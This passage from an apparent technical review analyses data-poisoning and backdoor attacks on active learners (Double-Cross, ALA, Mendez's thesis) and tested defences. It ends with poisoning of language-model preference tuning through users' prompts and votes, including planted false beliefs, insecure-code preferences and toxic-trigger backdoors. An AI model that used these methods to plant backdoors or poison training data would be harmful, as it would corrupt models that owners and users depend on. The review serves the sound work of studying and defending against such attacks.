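The 95% requirement limits the average error, so it would not necessarily stop a small number of altered lorries. Suppose an attacker plants 50 of them among 10,000 images. The service uses 10% of a data set this size for validation, so about five of the 50 would be among the validation images. Human workers would label those five as lorries, exposing the model's mistakes. But if the model were confident about half of the 1,000 validation images, five extra errors would lower its measured accuracy by only one percentage point, and the threshold might rise slightly or not at all.

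A related attack shows that planted items can do harm without human labels. In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Carlini (2021) manipulated models that learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Planting examples that made up 0.1% of the data set was enough. Carlini points out that unlabelled data are easy to poison because they receive less review than labelled data. The models in that study did not choose items for people to label, so the result supports the general idea of the second route but does not show how well it would work on SageMaker.

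The altered lorries would be difficult to use against the built-in service. The service does not offer automatic labelling for jobs in which new items keep arriving, so the attacker has to plant the images before the job begins, when the labelling model they need to query may not exist yet. However, an owner can start a job with the model from an earlier job, and an attacker who can query that model could prepare images in advance. The cat with the black square needs no such preparation, because any reasonably accurate model will recognise the cat.

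## Backdoored images tuned to raise the learner's uncertainty (2025)

Zhi and colleagues tested a backdoor attack called ALA on a learner that requested 100 labels at a time from a pool of 10,000 pictures. The planted pictures had to compete with the others for a limited number of labels. This was harder than in the Double-Cross tests, where a planted picture only had to fall below a fixed margin, however many others did too. In the first round, nearly half of the 100 labels went to the attacker's pictures.

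The paper calls ALA the first attack of its kind and does not cite Double-Cross. ALA adds to that earlier attack a test in the pool setting, a comparison of three acquisition functions, and ordinary triggers from earlier backdoor research. It also assumes that the attacker knows far more than Double-Cross did, with access to the model's architecture and its parameters just before the learner selects items.

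### How the attacker makes the pictures

The owner in this scenario has a working model and wants to adapt it to new pictures that look different from the old ones. To imitate such pictures, the researchers applied one of 19 kinds of damage, at one of five strengths, to each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If the model still classified the result correctly, they tried again until it failed. The pool therefore has 10,000 pictures, all of which the model gets wrong at the start.

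The attacker ranks the pool by entropy, then looks through the pictures in order and keeps those of the target class. Planting 0.5% of the pool takes 50 such pictures. If a tenth of the pictures belong to the target class and they are spread evenly through the ranking, the attacker has to look at about 500, half as many as the owner will pay to have labelled in all ten rounds.

A genetic search then works on each picture separately:

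1. It makes 100 variants by adding noise, blurring, or changing the brightness or contrast.
2. It adds the trigger to every variant and calculates the model's entropy for each.
3. It keeps the variant with the highest entropy, removes the trigger, and starts again from there, for up to 15 steps.

The search adds the trigger before measuring the model's uncertainty because the trigger changes that uncertainty, sometimes drastically. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the attacker started from uncertain pictures and added one of the two triggers without any search. Entropy sampling selected none of them in the first round and only 2.0% by the tenth, while random choice reached 12.8%. The trigger had made the pictures less likely to be selected than ordinary ones. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues had predicted this kind of failure for a black square in the corner of a cat picture.

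ALA's attacker chooses pictures from the whole pool and replaces them, which also removes some of the pictures that would have competed for selection. An attacker who can only upload pictures would have to search their own for ones the learner is uncertain about.

This is a clean-label attack because every planted picture received its correct label, but a program supplied the labels. Nobody checked whether people could still recognise a 32-by-32-pixel picture after the initial damage, the trigger and up to 15 steps of noise and blur. A person would probably see one of the triggers, SIG, although the paper calls its triggers imperceptible. SIG lays a sine wave with a frequency of 6 and an amplitude of 50 over the picture. If the amplitude is on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, the wave makes six bands whose light and dark parts differ by 100 levels. The workers in the SageMaker test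 named the object despite the trigger, but their photographs were much larger and clearer.

### Forty-five of the first hundred labels

The main test used CIFAR-10, the SIG trigger and 50 planted pictures. The table gives the selection rates after all ten rounds and the final attack success rates, averaged over the ten possible target classes.

| Selection rule | Selected, no search | Selected, 15 steps | Success, no search | Success, 15 steps |
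|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 29.1% | 89.4% | 29.7% | 43.7% |
| Margin | 14.6% | 35.5% | 21.0% | 30.0% |
| Least confidence | 28.5% | 95.8% | 27.1% | 48.2% |
| Random | 7.6% | 8.6% | 14.6% | 16.4% |

With entropy sampling and 15 steps, the learner selected 89.4% of the 50 backdoored images, all in the first round. They took up about 45 of the first 100 labels, compared with about 48 under least confidence, 16 under margin, and fewer than one under random choice. The enrichment factor for entropy in that round was 0.447 / 0.005, or about 89, close to the ceiling of 100 for a 1% budget. By the end of the tenth round, the same 45 images made up 4.5% of 1,000 labels, and the factor had fallen to about 9.

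Planting more pictures gives the attacker more labels but a lower factor, because the planted pictures displace each other in the selection. With 100 planted pictures in the pool, entropy sampling selected about 73 in the first round, for a factor of 73. Ren and colleagues found the same tendency in data for language models. Enrichment rose as the share of planted records fell, and it was still above 10 when they made up 1% of the pool.

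Planted pictures that missed the first round were rarely selected later. Margin sampling selected 32.4% of the planted pictures at once and only another 3.1 percentage points over the next nine rounds. That is under 5% of those left, whereas random selection would have taken about 9%. Zhi and colleagues attribute this to the decision boundary moving after retraining. Another, more specific reason is probably that all the planted pictures carry the same trigger and label, so a model that has learned from some of them becomes confident about the rest. Müller and Böttinger's planted items avoided this by having contradictory labels. Because so few planted pictures are selected later, ALA's attacker needs accurate knowledge of the model only at the first selection after planting.

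The success rates slightly overstate the trigger's effect. A model that ignored the trigger would still average 10%, because each test picture would receive one of the ten labels and so count as a success for one of the ten target classes. This assumes that the tests include pictures already in the target class, as some of the results suggest. If so, 43.7% means that the trigger redirected about 37% of pictures from other classes, and the 16.4% for random choice means about 7%. Double-Cross averaged 67.7% on the same collection, but over 50 rounds and with a stronger trigger at test time than in training.

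For comparison, the researchers forced all 50 planted pictures into the first round and measured 46.0%. They call this an estimated upper bound, but least confidence reached 48.2%. The 46.0% figure is the same for every length of search, so it probably comes from a single set of pictures that the search had not altered. With only three repetitions of each run, the two-point gap may also be due to chance.

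Most of the benefit came in the first five steps. By then, entropy sampling selected 75.9% of the planted pictures and the success rate was 43.6%. Ten more steps raised the selection rate by 13.5 percentage points but the success rate by only 0.1.

Zhi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.698 between selection rate and success rate in this setting. The correlation across all 120 pairs of values they publish is about 0.97, so they may have averaged correlations from separate runs. The correlation comes mainly from differences between the selection rules. Entropy and least confidence picked far more planted pictures than the other two rules, and their backdoors succeeded far more often.

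The backdoor did not lower accuracy on clean pictures. On CIFAR-10, the model trained with entropy sampling classified 55.2% of the genuine pool correctly after the attack, against 55.0% in a run without planted pictures. Random selection reached 57.8%, so the owner took on the risk of entropy sampling without gaining accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, entropy sampling did help, reaching 53.1% against 50.3% for random selection.

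### Why margin sampling held up better

Margin sampling selected about a third of the planted pictures on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, with the same trigger and the same share of planted pictures, it selected 11.8% of them, hardly more than the 9.4% selected by random choice, while entropy sampling selected 86.2%.

The search raised entropy, which does not necessarily narrow the gap between the two most probable classes. For example, a model might give a picture a probability of 0.28 for one class and 0.08 for each of the other nine. The picture's entropy would be 2.17, close to the maximum of 2.30, and its least-confidence score would be a high 0.72. But its margin would be 0.20, so margin sampling would prefer a picture whose two leading classes were almost tied, even if that picture had far lower entropy.

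Genuine pictures are also harder to outrank on margin. A model can easily give cat and dog similar probabilities for a blurred photograph, but it gives all ten classes similar probabilities for few photographs. If the margins in a pool of 10,000 were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the 100 top-ranked pictures would all have margins below 0.01. A picture with nearly even probabilities across all ten classes would qualify, but the search evidently did not get that far in most cases.

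So the result does not show that margin sampling is safer. An attacker who knew the owner used it could search for small margins instead, as the grey-box version of Double-Cross did. Zhi and colleagues did not report such a search.

### The 94% headline and the weaker trigger

The abstract gives success rates of up to 94%. The 94% result is from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, with the SIG trigger (a sine wave), 1% of the pool planted and 15 search steps. Random choice reached 84.4% under the same conditions, so selection added about ten points. Random choice had put only 11% of the planted pictures into training, so the model learned the sine wave from very few examples. The paper also reports a 43% improvement over random choice. The largest gap in any single test was 41.5 points, on SVHN with 0.5% planted and five search steps.

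The other trigger, called CL, did much worse. CL attacks alter a picture so that its own content misleads the model, which leaves a small added pattern as the best clue to the label. The table compares the two triggers with 1% planted and 15 steps. In the "All at once" test, every planted picture enters in the first round.

| Collection | Trigger | Selected by entropy | Success, entropy | Success, random | Success, all at once |
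|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SIG | 73.6% | 48.1% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | SIG | 79.7% | 34.2% | 21.6% | 31.5% |
| SVHN | SIG | 86.2% | 94.0% | 84.4% | 94.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | CL | 74.0% | 33.8% | 11.5% | 66.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | CL | 61.8% | 22.4% | 13.3% | 47.6% |
| SVHN | CL | 67.3% | 10.1% | 10.1% | 10.1% |

On SVHN, the CL trigger had no effect. The learner selected two thirds of the planted pictures, but the success rate stayed at the 10% expected from a model that ignores the trigger. It stayed there even when all the planted pictures entered the training set at once.

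The CIFAR-10 results are more puzzling, because CL was the stronger trigger there when all the planted pictures were added at once. Without the search, CL had a lower success rate than SIG under entropy sampling (15.1% against 30.5%), but the learner had selected only about 11 of the 100 CL pictures. The search got far more of them selected, yet the success rate remained low. With 1% planted, the learner selected 74 searched CL pictures and the success rate was 33.8%, whereas 50 CL pictures forced in together at 0.5% gave 55.1%. The search had therefore probably damaged the pictures. Noise and blur can undo the careful alterations on which CL depends, and a search for high entropy favours variants that leave the model uncertain over those that clearly mislead it. The SIG wave is added to the finished variant and does not depend on such details. Ren and colleagues met the same conflict when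 they rewrote harmful records to score well.

The number of selected pictures is a poor guide to harm when the pictures differ. *Pick Your Poison* found that even sets of equal size drawn from the same collection of poisoned examples can differ greatly in effect, partly because some examples duplicate each other's influence and others reinforce it.

Success rates also varied widely between target classes. With SIG and 1% planted, more than half of the CIFAR-10 classes had success rates above 50%, and some were above 70%. Aeroplanes were the easiest target for SIG and birds for CL. SIG also worked well with ships, but CL failed with them. An attacker who is free to choose the target class can expect a higher success rate than the average, but may get a much lower one if the attack requires a particular class.

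### Pictures tuned on a different model

ALA's most serious limit is its dependence on the owner's exact model. When Zhi and colleagues tuned pictures on one model and offered them to another with a different architecture or different random starting weights, the selection and success rates fell to about those of random choice. They tried the usual techniques for making attacks carry over, such as tuning on several models together, without success. They give no figures for these tests, but they explain that the pictures that produce the most uncertainty in one model often don't do so in another, even when the two perform about equally well.

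An attacker who trains a private substitute for the owner's model would therefore gain little. This is consistent with the success of Double-Cross's black-box version, which used only predicted labels, because that attacker queried the victim model directly and so fitted the trigger to the same model that would later do the selecting. Both settings are called "black-box", but the failure that Zhi and colleagues report concerns attackers who have to work with a substitute.

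ALA might need less access than its threat model specifies. With the SIG trigger, the search needs only each variant's class probabilities, which a grey-box attacker could get by querying the owner's model. Testing 100 variants per picture at each step, for 50 pictures and 15 steps, would take 75,000 queries, plus one for each picture in the initial ranking. Five steps, which worked almost as well on CIFAR-10, would take 25,000. Double-Cross used up to 520,000 on ImageNet. Nobody has tested this version of ALA. It would fail if the owner retrained the model between the queries and the selection, or if the model returned only labels, which would leave no entropy to compare.

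If an owner deploys a public model unchanged and then starts to adapt it by active learning, anyone can download the version that will make the first selection. ALA gets nearly all its pictures selected at that point. An owner who trains the public model further before using it may be safer, but the transfer tests do not settle this because they compared separately built models, not a model with a further-trained version of itself.

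ALA targets the decision boundary, the part of a model that varies most between training runs. The other attacks that used copies were easier, because a faithful copy of Ren and colleagues' selector or of Müller and Böttinger's public extractor gives the same results as the original.

Zhi and colleagues suggest that owners could randomise or combine acquisition functions, but they did not test this defence on ALA. David Miller's group had tested it on linear classifiers in 2017.

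### Adding the trigger before or after selection

Mendez measured how much an attacker loses by leaving the trigger untuned. In the thesis's fourth experiment, Mendez trained two copies of a small image network, with a learner that requested 1,500 labels in each of 15 rounds. For one copy, the attacker added a trigger to random pictures in the pool, which the learner might not select. For the other, the attacker added it to random pictures that the learner had already selected.

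Mendez used the thesis's random poisoning method here and studied correct labels in a separate experiment, so the pictures with triggers probably received the attacker's label whatever they showed, which would make these attacks not clean-label. The datasets were MNIST's digits, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of traffic signs in 43 classes. The column headings give the percentage of pictures that the attacker altered.

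| Collection | Trigger | Before selection, 1% | After selection, 1% | Before selection, 5% | After selection, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LIRA | 86.8% | 99.7% | 62.2% | 100.0% |
| MNIST | WaNet | 98.6% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| GTSRB | LIRA | 53.7% | 75.4% | 85.6% | 87.2% |
| GTSRB | WaNet | 62.8% | 86.5% | 89.6% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LIRA | 81.5% | 87.7% | 79.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 51.0% | 89.3% | 75.1% | 98.2% |

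Adding the trigger after selection worked better in all 12 comparisons. The largest gap was for WaNet on CIFAR-10 with 1% altered, where the success rate rose from 51.0% to 89.3%.

The gap between the two results must have a cause other than the different meanings of "1%". In one case, 1% of the whole pool was altered, which for CIFAR-10 means 474 of 47,400 pictures. In the other, 1% of each batch of selected pictures was altered, which means 15 pictures in each of 15 batches, or 225 in total. The learner labelled 22,500 pictures, a little under half of the pool, so random selection would also have picked about 225 of the 474 altered pictures. The learner may have selected fewer pictures with triggers than chance would have, or selected them later, when the model had fewer rounds left to learn from them. The thesis reports success rates for this experiment but no selection rates, so its results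 cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Altering five times as many pictures with LIRA before selection unexpectedly lowered the success rate, from 86.8% to 62.2% on MNIST and from 81.5% to 79.4% on CIFAR-10. The experiment used five random seeds, so individual figures in the table are somewhat uncertain.

On GTSRB, accuracy on clean pictures fell by 16 to 32 percentage points when the trigger was added before selection and by 9 to 14 points when it was added afterwards. An owner would probably notice either drop. Mendez writes that accuracy on clean pictures hardly suffered, which is not true for this dataset.

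Double-Cross and ALA tune their pictures to try to recover roughly the advantage of adding a trigger after selection. ALA almost fully recovered it for the SIG trigger on CIFAR-10, where the result with entropy sampling was within about two points of the result when all 50 pictures were forced in.

In Mendez's first experiment, however, an attacker using simple patches and wrong labels did best by altering the selected pictures the model was most certain about. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, this raised the success rate to about 90%, while altering the pictures it was least certain about gave less than 10%.

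The labels explain why this looks like the opposite of ALA's approach. Training on a picture changes a model most when the model had given the picture's label a low probability. If the model confidently classifies a picture as a lorry, the wrong label "cat" changes it a great deal and the correct label hardly at all. An attacker limited to correct labels therefore benefits from using uncertain pictures, because they are more likely to be selected and they change the model more. An attacker who controls the labels would prefer pictures the model classifies correctly with confidence, but uncertainty sampling seldom selects those.

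## Defences tested against planted and mislabelled items

Most of the defences so far came from the people who built the attacks. These were mixed selection rules in 2017, then an unfrozen feature extractor and robust training in 2021. In *Active Learning Under Malicious Mislabeling and Poisoning Attacks*, Lin, Luley and Xiong (2021) started from the defence instead, designing an active learner to withstand both planted items and a dishonest annotator.

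### A learner that looks for unfamiliar items

The learner starts with some randomly chosen labelled items and sorts the unlabelled ones into clusters by their features. From each cluster it selects the items whose nearest labelled item is farthest away. Lin and colleagues warn that uncertainty sampling can help attackers, because planted items often lie near the decision boundary. They still use uncertainty, but measure it using some of the altered pictures described below.

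After an annotator labels a picture, a program also makes several altered copies of it for training, some with random noise and some with the small changes that an evasion attack would use to fool the current model. Every copy keeps the original's label, so no one has to label the extra images. If the original had a wrong label or contained an attacker's trigger, the copies would repeat it.

The learner also checks its annotators. It tests each retrained model on a secret set of labelled items. If accuracy falls by more than a chosen amount, three other people relabel the newest items. The learner discards any item the three disagree on. If they agree with each other but not with the original annotator, it trusts that annotator less.

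Lin and colleagues chose three people because humans label CIFAR-10 pictures correctly 93.91% of the time. The chance that at least one of the three is right is 1 − 0.0609³, or 99.98%. But the rule keeps a picture only if all three agree, and the chance that all three are right is 0.9391³, or about 83%. So honest mistakes alone would remove about 17% of the pictures under review, probably the hardest ones.

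### One dishonest annotator in eleven

The test used only the aeroplanes and frogs in CIFAR-10, with 3,000 training pictures and 2,000 test pictures. A program simulated eleven annotators. Ten were honest but made mistakes 5% of the time, and the eleventh labelled aeroplanes as frogs. For comparison, the researchers ran a learner that selected pictures at random.

Without the dishonest annotator, random selection needed 1,186 labels on average to reach 89% accuracy, and the new method needed 572. With the dishonest annotator, random selection stayed between 44% and 52%, about as good as guessing, even after using all 3,000 pictures. The new method still reached 89% using about a third of the pictures.

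The random learner's accuracy falls surprisingly far. If the eleven annotators shared the work equally, the dishonest one would mislabel only about 9% of the aeroplanes. A model that calls every picture a frog scores 50%, so the result looks more like the effect of mislabelling nearly all the aeroplanes. The paper does not explain how the annotators divided the work.

It is also unclear which part of the method helped, because the random learner lacked the new selection rule, the altered copies and the checks on annotators. The checks probably mattered most, since no other part tests whether a label is correct. Random selection with the same checks might have done as well.

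*Adversarial Active Learning in the Presence of Weak and Malicious Oracles* (2019) considers a harsher case, in which a large share of annotators may lie strategically. In *Corruption Robust Active Learning*, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved a guarantee for a stream in which an adversary corrupts some labels. If C of n items are corrupt, their algorithm needs roughly C extra labels, and its error is at most on the order of ε + C/n, where ε is the owner's target error. With 50 corrupt items in 10,000, C/n is 0.5%. The harm therefore depends on the attacker's share of the whole stream, and the learner's selection of items does not multiply it.

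This guarantee covers overall error. A backdoored model can satisfy it because ordinary inputs rarely contain the trigger. Planted items with correct labels do not count as corrupt.

### Sixty-seven planted pictures

For the poisoning test, Lin and colleagues used the feature-collision method of Shafahi and colleagues, which gives planted pictures the features of one test picture from the other class so that the model misclassifies that test picture. Here, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters in each round and can add pictures to the pool. The researchers kept only the 67 planted pictures that had fooled the baseline model.

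The two learners had similar test accuracy under this attack, and the new method again needed about half as many labels. But test accuracy cannot show whether the defence worked, because the attack is meant to change the prediction for only one picture. One extra error in 2,000 lowers accuracy by 0.05 percentage points. The check on the secret set would miss such an attack for the same reason. The paper does not report how many of the chosen pictures the models misclassified.

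The test also provides little evidence about items built to be selected, because the attacker did not try to get these pictures selected. An aeroplane picture with the features of a frog lies among the frog pictures, so a learner that selects distant items is unlikely to choose it. Some of the planted pictures may never have left the pool.

An attacker who knew the selection rule would plant pictures with features unlike any others, perhaps near Müller and Böttinger's vector of zeros. The learner would probably select one picture there and then ignore the rest, because they would lie very close to a labelled picture. The attacker would therefore have to scatter the planted pictures. Lin and colleagues did not test such an attack, or any backdoor with a trigger. Two classes as different as aeroplanes and frogs also give an attacker fewer borderline cases to imitate and fewer contradictory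 labels to exploit than ten classes would.

*Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that selecting for variety is safe. Zhao and Wressnegger tried several ways of choosing a clean subset from a labelled training set in which 5% of the pictures carried a trigger. They rejected one of these, k-centre greedy, which repeatedly chooses the item farthest from those already chosen, because a subset that covers the whole data set is more likely to include the planted pictures.

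### Why a filter removes the wrong items

An owner could instead screen out suspicious items before the learner sees them. Pi, Lu and colleagues (2016) studied this problem for documents in *Defending active learning against adversarial inputs in automated document classification*, which the Double-Cross researchers cite among methods that look for anomalies. Screening for anomalies is difficult because new kinds of documents are anomalies too, and an active learner is supposed to find them.

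Suppose a pool of 10,000 items contains 50 planted ones and 50 genuine examples of a new kind, such as a type of fraud that nobody has labelled yet. The owner can make the filter strict or lenient. All the numbers are invented.

| Items | In the pool | Removed by strict filter | Removed by lenient filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 50 | 45 | 20 |
| Genuine, new kind | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Genuine, familiar | 9,900 | 198 | 50 |
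| Total | 10,000 | 283 | 80 |

The strict filter removes 90% of the planted items and only 2.4% of the genuine ones, but those genuine items include four fifths of the new fraud. The lenient filter keeps most of the fraud but leaves 30 planted items in the pool. If the learner selects 80% of those, they take up 24 of the next 100 labels.

The owner could ask people to inspect the flagged items instead of deleting them, but the strict filter would require 283 inspections and the owner can afford only 100 labels. The inspectors might also have to look for a hidden pattern in items that otherwise seem ordinary. Checking whether the flagged items resemble each other would not show whether they were planted, because examples of a new fraud may also be alike.

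Miller and colleagues note in their 2019 review that a detector's hits and false alarms can both vary with the strength of the attack. An attacker can therefore use a fainter trigger to avoid detection, though this makes the backdoor somewhat less effective.

### Keeping the items that a model finds hard

Zhao and Wressnegger avoid part of this conflict by filtering after labelling and keeping the difficult items. A model usually learns planted items faster than genuine ones, because the trigger makes the label easy to predict, and its predictions for them soon become very confident. The defence trains a model on all the data for 40 passes and records the entropy of its prediction for every item after each pass. During these passes it also makes the model's predictions less certain for items that are already hard, which widens the entropy gap between planted and genuine items. It then trains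 a new model on only the items with the highest total entropy.

The researchers tried eight backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, each of which succeeded at least 95% of the time without a defence. With the defence, the average success rate was 1.8% and the highest was 5.7%. Accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed. Under five earlier defences, the attacks' average success rates were between 15% and 44%, and each defence failed against at least one attack. One of the eight attacks was the clean-label attack that Zhi and colleagues called CL, used here without any search for uncertainty. The defence reduced its success rate to 0.9%.

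This is strong evidence that the defence works against ordinary backdoors, but it could fail with an active learner. It keeps pictures the model is unsure about, and Double-Cross and ALA choose or alter pictures so that the model is unsure about them. The defence may still work, because the attackers raised the model's uncertainty before it had trained on the trigger. Once the model has seen the same trigger with the same label many times, it should become confident, as it apparently did in the later rounds of ALA.

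Müller and Böttinger's items would be much harder to remove this way, because their contradictory labels keep a small head uncertain however long it trains. The defence would tend to keep these items and discard genuine ones.

Zhao and Wressnegger considered attackers who deliberately make their items uncertain or hard to learn, but those items went straight into the training set without a learner having to select them. The defence also keeps only about 55% of CIFAR-10. That loss is acceptable with 50,000 labelled pictures, but an owner who has paid for 1,000 labels would lose about 450 of them.

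### Four other proposals

Each of the following proposals attacks one of the three conditions for a successful planted item: selection, a suitable label and harm in training.

| Proposal | Condition attacked | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Let annotators refuse an item | Suitable label | Tested on Double-Cross pictures |
| Cap the selected items per contributor | Selection | Only proposed |
| Combine acquisition functions | Selection | Tested on linear classifiers, only proposed against ALA |
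| Check the retrained model for backdoors | Harm in training | Tested on ordinary backdoors |

Refusal should work best on items with no clear answer, such as the blended digits of 2017, though nobody has tested it on those with human annotators. It did little against Double-Cross, where SageMaker returned only four of the 210 pictures with a trigger as "unsure". Annotators might catch more if they had a separate button for reporting a strange texture. Even a successful refusal uses up an annotator's time, so an attacker who only wants to waste the budget still partly succeeds. Annotators will also refuse some genuine hard cases, which may be the ones the owner most needs labelled.

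A cap limits how many of one contributor's items can be sent for labelling. With a limit of two, ALA's attacker would have needed 23 accounts to get 45 pictures into the first round, and the Double-Cross run with 778 planted Rottweilers would have needed 389. Whether this stops an attacker depends on the price of an account. An advertising platform that verifies its customers could make accounts expensive, but a site that accepts any email address could not. Pictures collected from the web may have no identifiable contributor. The limit must also apply across rounds, or an attacker can use the same trigger again in later ones.

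Unlike a filter, a cap does not penalise an item for being unusual. But it causes problems when one honest contributor supplies most of the new material, such as the first hospital to treat a new disease. There appears to be no published test of a cap on an active learner, although simulating one would take few resources.

Combining acquisition functions helps only if they rank the planted items differently. Zhi and colleagues tuned their planted images for entropy, but on CIFAR-10 least confidence selected even more of them than entropy did, while margin selected about a third. A learner that picked one of these three rules at random for the first round would on average have selected about 73% of the planted images. An attacker could probably raise this share by tuning the images for all three rules together.

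A useful mixture of selection rules therefore needs one that does not depend on uncertainty, such as random choice, which selected about 1% of the planted pictures in the first round. The 2017 tests of mixed selection included such a rule. Müller and Böttinger assumed that the attacker does not know the selection rule, so hiding it would not be enough.

The last proposal is to check for damage after training, in case planted items got in. Miller and colleagues explain that if the starting data are clean, an owner can train the model with and without the new data and compare its accuracy on clean test items. This should expose an attack like Müller and Böttinger's, but not a backdoor. Their review also covers methods that detect a backdoor without access to the poisoned training data.

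Some of these methods search for a small change that sends pictures from every other class to the same label. They may do worse against Double-Cross, whose trigger is faint and covers the whole picture, but the Double-Cross paper leaves that test to others. An active learner's owner still has the model from before each round, so if a check finds a backdoor, the owner can return to the previous version and inspect only the labels added since. This works only if the owner checks every round, because an unnoticed backdoor will also be in the version the owner returns to.

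## Poisoning preference tuning through users' own prompts and votes

The attackers in Double-Cross and ALA could not label their own pictures, but a user of a chat assistant can write a prompt and rate the answer. If the developer trains on that rating, the user has supplied both the item and its label, so an attacker does not need an annotator to cooperate or make a mistake.

### How a vote changes a language model

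Preference tuning adjusts a trained language model towards answers that people like. In its classic form, a reward model learns to score responses from preference pairs, in which a person has marked the better of two. If it gives the preferred response r₁ and the other r₂, it predicts the person's choice with probability

σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))),

and training raises that probability. Scores of 2 and 1 give 73%. Scores of 2 and 4 give only 12%, so that pair changes the reward model much more. The language model then answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model limits the change.

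Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model. In place of each score it uses β ln(π / π₀), where π is the probability that the language model now gives the response, π₀ is the original model's probability, and β is a constant. Each pair therefore changes the language model directly. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) does not even need pairs, only single responses with a thumbs-up (f = 1) or a thumbs-down (f = −1). It minimises

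1 − σ(f β [ln(π / π₀) − z]),

where z measures how far the model has drifted overall. A thumbs-up makes the response more likely and a thumbs-down makes it less likely.

Developers do train on such votes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. OpenAI also uses votes and side-by-side preferences from users to compare new versions. Some training signals don't require a vote. Daily Dose of Data Science reports that the makers of the coding assistant Cursor reward their model when users keep its edits and penalise it when they send a dissatisfied follow-up. An updated model can reach users as often as every five hours.

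This access differs from that of the attacker studied in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), who can only flip preference labels in a fixed data set and cannot add new comparisons.

### Voting for answers that the user prompted

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker with an ordinary user's access, who chooses the prompts and votes but cannot write the responses. The attacker's prompts make the model about equally likely to give a false answer and an ordinary one. The attacker then upvotes the false answer or downvotes the ordinary one.

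The even split matters because it gives the attacker the most influence per attempt, on average. Suppose only two answers are possible and the model gives the false one with probability p. The attacker can upvote it in a fraction p of attempts, and each upvote pushes the model in proportion to 1 − p, the same factor that favoured uncertain pictures in Double-Cross. The average push per attempt is therefore proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.09 when p is 0.1 or 0.9.

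It is harder to say whether such a vote is a wrong label than whether a picture of a Rottweiler is mislabeled. A thumbs-up for a false claim is wrong if the vote is supposed to reward truth. But the model did what the prompt asked, so a reviewer who judged only instruction-following might agree with the vote.

In the main tests, the researchers used KTO to train Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 2,000 items. Of these, 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of feedback. The researchers then questioned the model without the attacker's instructions. In forced-choice questions, they recorded how often the model gave the false statement a higher probability than the ordinary one. They also let it answer freely.

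| Planted content | Forced choice, before | Forced choice, after | Free answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 5% | 51% or 65% | No effect |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% | No effect |
| Insecure code | 0–3% | 53% | 60% |

For the invented animal, the higher figure comes from prompts that also contained the question other users would later ask. An attacker with privileged access, who could also write the responses, reached 97%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of the model's abilities would not have exposed the attack.

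The last column is the most important because other users mostly ask open questions. The false claims about the animal and the financial markets did not appear in free answers even when 40% of the 5,000 training items were poisoned. In a preliminary run, the false content appeared in 16% of answers, but 5,000 of the 10,000 items were poisoned, so the attacker would have to supply half of all the feedback.

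Insecure code was a more practical target. The votes favoured code that skips a standard check on a server's identity. Hilel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows than to make it accept a new fact. However, it is unclear how many poisoned items this attack used. The paper's original version attributes the 53% to 2,000 poisoned items in a set of 5,000, while the revised version gives the standard 200 in 2,000.

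The group also concludes that the number of poisoned items matters more than their share. When 1,000 poisoned items about financial news were mixed with 2,000 ordinary items, the forced-choice rate was 85%, and with 10,000 ordinary items it was still 73%. The revised paper describes the second case as a ratio of 1 to 100, but the original figures give 1 to 10. The ordinary items were unlikely to counteract the attack, because they were about other subjects and Zephyr had already trained on the collection they came from. Honest votes on the same subject might counteract it more effectively.

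Results with DPO were weaker. The revised paper reports an effect of 11% in forced choice and 5% in free answers for the invented animal. It describes this as comparable to KTO, although KTO's effects were much larger, at 51% and 65%. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also found a limited effect with DPO, even though its attacker poisoned whole preference pairs. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, Pythia expressed the intended hostility to AI in 30% of tests and Qwen in 7%. The models had learned to some extent to prefer the poisoned responses, but that preference carried over only partly to what they wrote.

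Hilel and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on KTO, tried only a few kinds of content, and used open models that may lack the safeguards of commercial ones. When they checked whether models would produce the false answers on request, Qwen2.5-7B did so about 47% of the time and Zephyr 68%. But a script assembled the training set and assigned the votes, so the experiments were not a continuous attack through a live service.

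The poisoned items went into training without a selection step. The study therefore shows that they do harm once included, but not that they can get selected by an active learner. Such a learner might well favour prompts on which the model is evenly split, but the experiment did not test this.

### Prompts that exploit a reward model's mistakes

An earlier study, *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024), gave the attacker less control. It assumed that users supply only prompts, while the language model writes the answers and an existing reward model produces the scores used in training. The attacker cannot vote and knows neither model, so the attack depends on the reward model giving high scores to bad answers. In effect, the reward model is an automatic annotator that mislabels the item.

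The attacker wanted to create a backdoor that makes answers more toxic when a prompt contains a common name or word, such as a politician's name or "iPhone". The attacker used a small substitute model to prepare prompts that led to toxic answers but still got high scores from a substitute reward model. One method selected existing sentences that had this effect, and the other calculated additions to the prompt that steered the model towards such answers.

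The attacker needs few accounts. Chen and colleagues considered training sets of 4,000 to 20,000 prompts, so poisoning 1% takes 40 to 200 prompts. Users whose prompts went into InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, contributed about 38 each. At that rate, the attacker would need two to six ordinary-looking accounts, though Chen and colleagues allow for up to ten.

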